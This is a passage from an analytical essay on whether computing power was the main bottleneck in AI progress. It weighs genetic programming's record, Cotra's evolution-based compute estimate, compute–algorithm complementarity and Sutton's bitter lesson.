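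How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under one view, the self-indication assumption, a person's own existence favors hypotheses on which more observers exist. If half of all planets with life produced intelligence, there would be 500,000 times as many civilizations as if one in a million did. Someone who accepts this assumption would favor the first hypothesis by that factor before looking at any fossils. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to reaching this conclusion with almost no evidence. Under the common alternatives to this assumption, they find the biological record compatible with intelligence being exceptionally hard to evolve, although it rules out many particular ways that could be true.

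Evidence from other animals helps somewhat in judging how much luck human intelligence required. Shulman observes in a set of slides that octopuses, crows and elephants developed considerable intelligence from a common ancestor resembling a flatworm. If human intelligence took great luck, the luck must have come either in that ancestor, whose nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, or after our lineage had reached the level of intelligence these animals have.

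If evolution produced intelligence only through luck, even a genetic programming run with as much computation as evolution used would probably fail. The reply that appeals to natural evolution therefore works only if intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, and Koza's results are not evidence for or against that.

### Problems with the estimates

The estimates count the computation in animals' nervous systems but leave out what it would take to simulate the world the animals lived in. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects for this reason to treating Cotra's figure as an upper bound, since the environments needed to evolve intelligence might require far more computation than the text or simple games that AI systems train on. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning could require much less than a realistic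 one. Nobody has built one that works, and the limited worlds of Tierra and Avida suggest that building one may be difficult.

In a two-month project in 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt reworked Cotra's estimate in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*. Their draft gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, only five times lower than hers. They warn that some inputs vary by many orders of magnitude and that any conversion from operations to intelligence is rather abstract. Both estimates depend on that conversion, so their agreement is weak support.

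Even a sympathetic summary, Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, says that the number of assumptions in Cotra's method counts against its reliability. Cotra gave the evolution-based figure much less weight than her estimates from neural networks.

The estimates also can't serve as independent evidence for the compute thesis, because Cotra's forecast starts from an assumption that closely resembles it. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, her framework treats computing as a key bottleneck to AI progress.

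### Whether existing methods were enough

Version (a) of the compute thesis is that the methods of the time would have been enough on faster machines. GP's record counts heavily against this. Even Koza's group kept changing its methods, and later increases in computing power did not enable GP to produce long programs.

But the claim is about AI as a whole, so one adequate method would make it true. Convolutional neural networks, which include AlexNet, are the obvious candidate. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. AlexNet had the same basic design, and much of the difference was scale.

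AlexNet also needed a large set of labeled images and several techniques that made big networks easier to train. The language models that followed needed a new network design, the transformer, introduced in 2017. So version (a) is close to true for image recognition, where an old method with moderate changes did very well once it had enough data and computing power. It is much less plausible for general AI. GP's failure has little bearing on either judgment, because neural networks did not share its main weakness, the amount of trial and error needed to find good changes.

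### Computing and algorithms as complements

Computing power and algorithms can be complements, so that more of one makes the other more valuable. In that case it makes little sense to treat them as rival explanations, as in the argument against the thesis, or to ask which of them AI lacked.

Here is an invented example. An old method and a new one both improve with computing, C, but at different rates:

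error of old method = 10 × C^(−0.05)

error of new method = 31.6 × C^(−0.10)

| Computing available | Error of old method | Error of new method | Computing the old method needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 3.98 | 5.01 | 10⁶ |
| 10¹⁰ | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹² | 2.51 | 2.00 | 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁴ | 2.00 | 1.26 | 10¹⁸ |

A researcher limited to 10⁸ operations would reject the new method, but at 10¹⁴ operations it reduces the computation needed by a factor of 10,000. Although the improvement comes from the algorithm, nobody with a small computer could have observed it.

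Some of the recent work on evolving neural networks fits this pattern. EGGROLL builds its noise in a way that cuts the random numbers it stores for an n-by-n layer of weights by a factor of n/2. That factor is 5 when n is 10 and 2,048 when n is 4,096, so the idea would have been of little use on the small networks of the 1990s. Similarly, the random weight changes in *Neural Thickets* seldom improved small models, so the technique would have looked poor to anyone who could not test it on a large one.

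Many algorithmic gains don't depend on scale in this way. Hill climbing beat Koza's GP on the 11-multiplexer, and rewarding simpler functions let the logic function EQU evolve in Avida. Researchers could have found both improvements without a faster machine. These cases weaken the compute thesis, because some of GP's problems were visible on the hardware its users already had.

### Computing as a source of experiments

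Version (b) is the claim that computing was the binding constraint because it limited what researchers could try. An AlexNet-sized training run would have occupied Koza's thousand processors for about two weeks, even with unlimited memory and instant communication. A graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second takes about an hour and a quarter, so a researcher with one can do more than 100 runs in a week. That is enough to vary one thing at a time and to tell a real difference from luck.

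Between 2012 and 2019, researchers reduced the computing needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on its original task about 44-fold. Hardware that doubled in speed every 18 months would have become about 25 times faster over the same period. Better algorithms therefore contributed at least as much as faster machines, but researchers found them by training a great many networks.

Some experiments themselves require a great deal of computing. NASv3, a Google system from 2016, learned to design image-recognition networks by proposing a design, training it and measuring its accuracy. Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP on 800 graphics processors, about 2,500 times as much computing as Koza's longest run. Scoring a single candidate meant training an entire network, so a search of this kind was not feasible in 2002.

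The late success of evolution strategies fits version (b), because their strength became clear only once researchers could test them on many processors.

Koza's circuits fit the compute thesis less well. His group had spare computing power in the Parsytec years, but used it to produce more inventions instead of comparing GP with a simpler search. Cheap computing makes informative experiments possible, but researchers still have to choose to run them. Computing also became much cheaper in the two decades after 2002, yet GP researchers did not find a way to evolve long programs. That is evidence against version (b) for GP, but little evidence against it for AI as a whole, where other researchers found methods that worked.

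### Sutton's lesson

Version (c), that general methods which can use more computing win in the long run, is the hardest to test. In Sutton's account, researchers repeatedly build knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but later leads to a plateau. A breakthrough then comes from scaling up search and learning, the two methods that he says "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computing.

Someone who applied this advice in 1999 could easily have chosen GP, a general search that ran on many processors with nearly 100% efficiency. Bennett and colleagues contrasted this efficiency with that of the vast majority of computer calculations. By these standards, GP was a more promising use of a cluster than neural networks. But a method's ability to use more computing power turned out to be a poor guide to how much the method would benefit.

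Whether GP is a counterexample depends on how broadly one reads Sutton's lesson. If the lesson is that every general search method should keep improving as computing power grows, GP's record on programs contradicts it. Sutton wrote about which methods have won, and GP's failure is compatible with that. But this narrower reading is little help in predicting which methods will win.

A comparison with chess suggests that a search benefits from scale when each feasible increase in computing brings some improvement. The computing a chess program needs also grows exponentially, because each further move it looks ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine several times over. But looking one move further usually makes it play better. A GP search for a loop can use ten times as much computing and still gain nothing, because a nearly complete loop is often useless.

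The other possible defense is that GP searched without learning. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaZero, the 2017 DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go, used 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 130 times Koza's longest run. AlphaZero also searched, but each game it played against itself trained a network that guided the search in later games. Koza's runs kept nothing from one problem to use on the next.

GP evolves programs, so in principle it could have evolved one that learns, but scoring such a program takes a lot of compute. Cotra considered a network that picks up a new video game about as quickly as a person does. She assumed that it would be larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, would use at least 10¹¹ FLOP per second of play, and would need an hour of play for each test. Each test would then take at least 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The compute used in Koza's longest run would have been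 enough for at most about 2,400 tests, fewer than the 10,000 candidates his cluster normally held on each processor.

This defense is plausible, and FunSearch supports it, because random mutation reached a plateau on a problem where a trained model kept improving. But the defense should include a rule that someone could have applied in advance. Otherwise, a supporter could explain away any failure by saying that the method lacked the right kind of learning. One reasonable test is whether a method's results carry over from one problem to the next, since an observer in 1999 could have seen that GP's did not.

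The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for Sutton's approach to work, and what to do about the rest. GP's record partly answers this for search. GP worked where a computer could score candidates quickly and where partial solutions had some value, and adding processors did little to extend it to other problems.

### How much one method's record can prove

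A single failure refutes a claim about all methods and barely affects a claim that some method would have worked. Suppose that five families of AI methods existed in 1990, and that if version (a) is true, exactly one of them would have been enough. If each was equally likely to be that one, GP would fail with a probability of 80% even though version (a) was true. If version (a) is false, GP was certain to fail. Someone who began with even odds should then lower the probability of version (a) from 50% to

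0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1) ≈ 44%.

With ten families, the result is 47%. If GP's budget was enough for a fair test, the probability of the stronger claim, that any general method would have succeeded with enough hardware, drops to zero.

The five families are invented, and real methods are not independent of each other. GP's record is stronger evidence about methods that share its weaknesses. For example, a genetic algorithm that evolves sets of rules also relies on random changes and a single score, so it would probably have the same difficulty when several rules have to change together. The record is much weaker evidence about methods that calculate which way to adjust each part.

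Whether GP has had a fair test remains open for the largest amounts of computation. In 2026 Galop evolved two billion programs in a little over two hours on one graphics processor. The processor's peak speed for ordinary arithmetic is about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations a second, so the run could have performed at most about 5 × 10¹⁷ such operations. That maximum is less than the number of cycles in Koza's longest run and about 600,000 times less than the computation used to train GPT-3. Stimpson's extrapolation gives a strong reason to expect little from GP on general programming even with as much computation as GPT-3's training, but it is based on programs of about a dozen statements.
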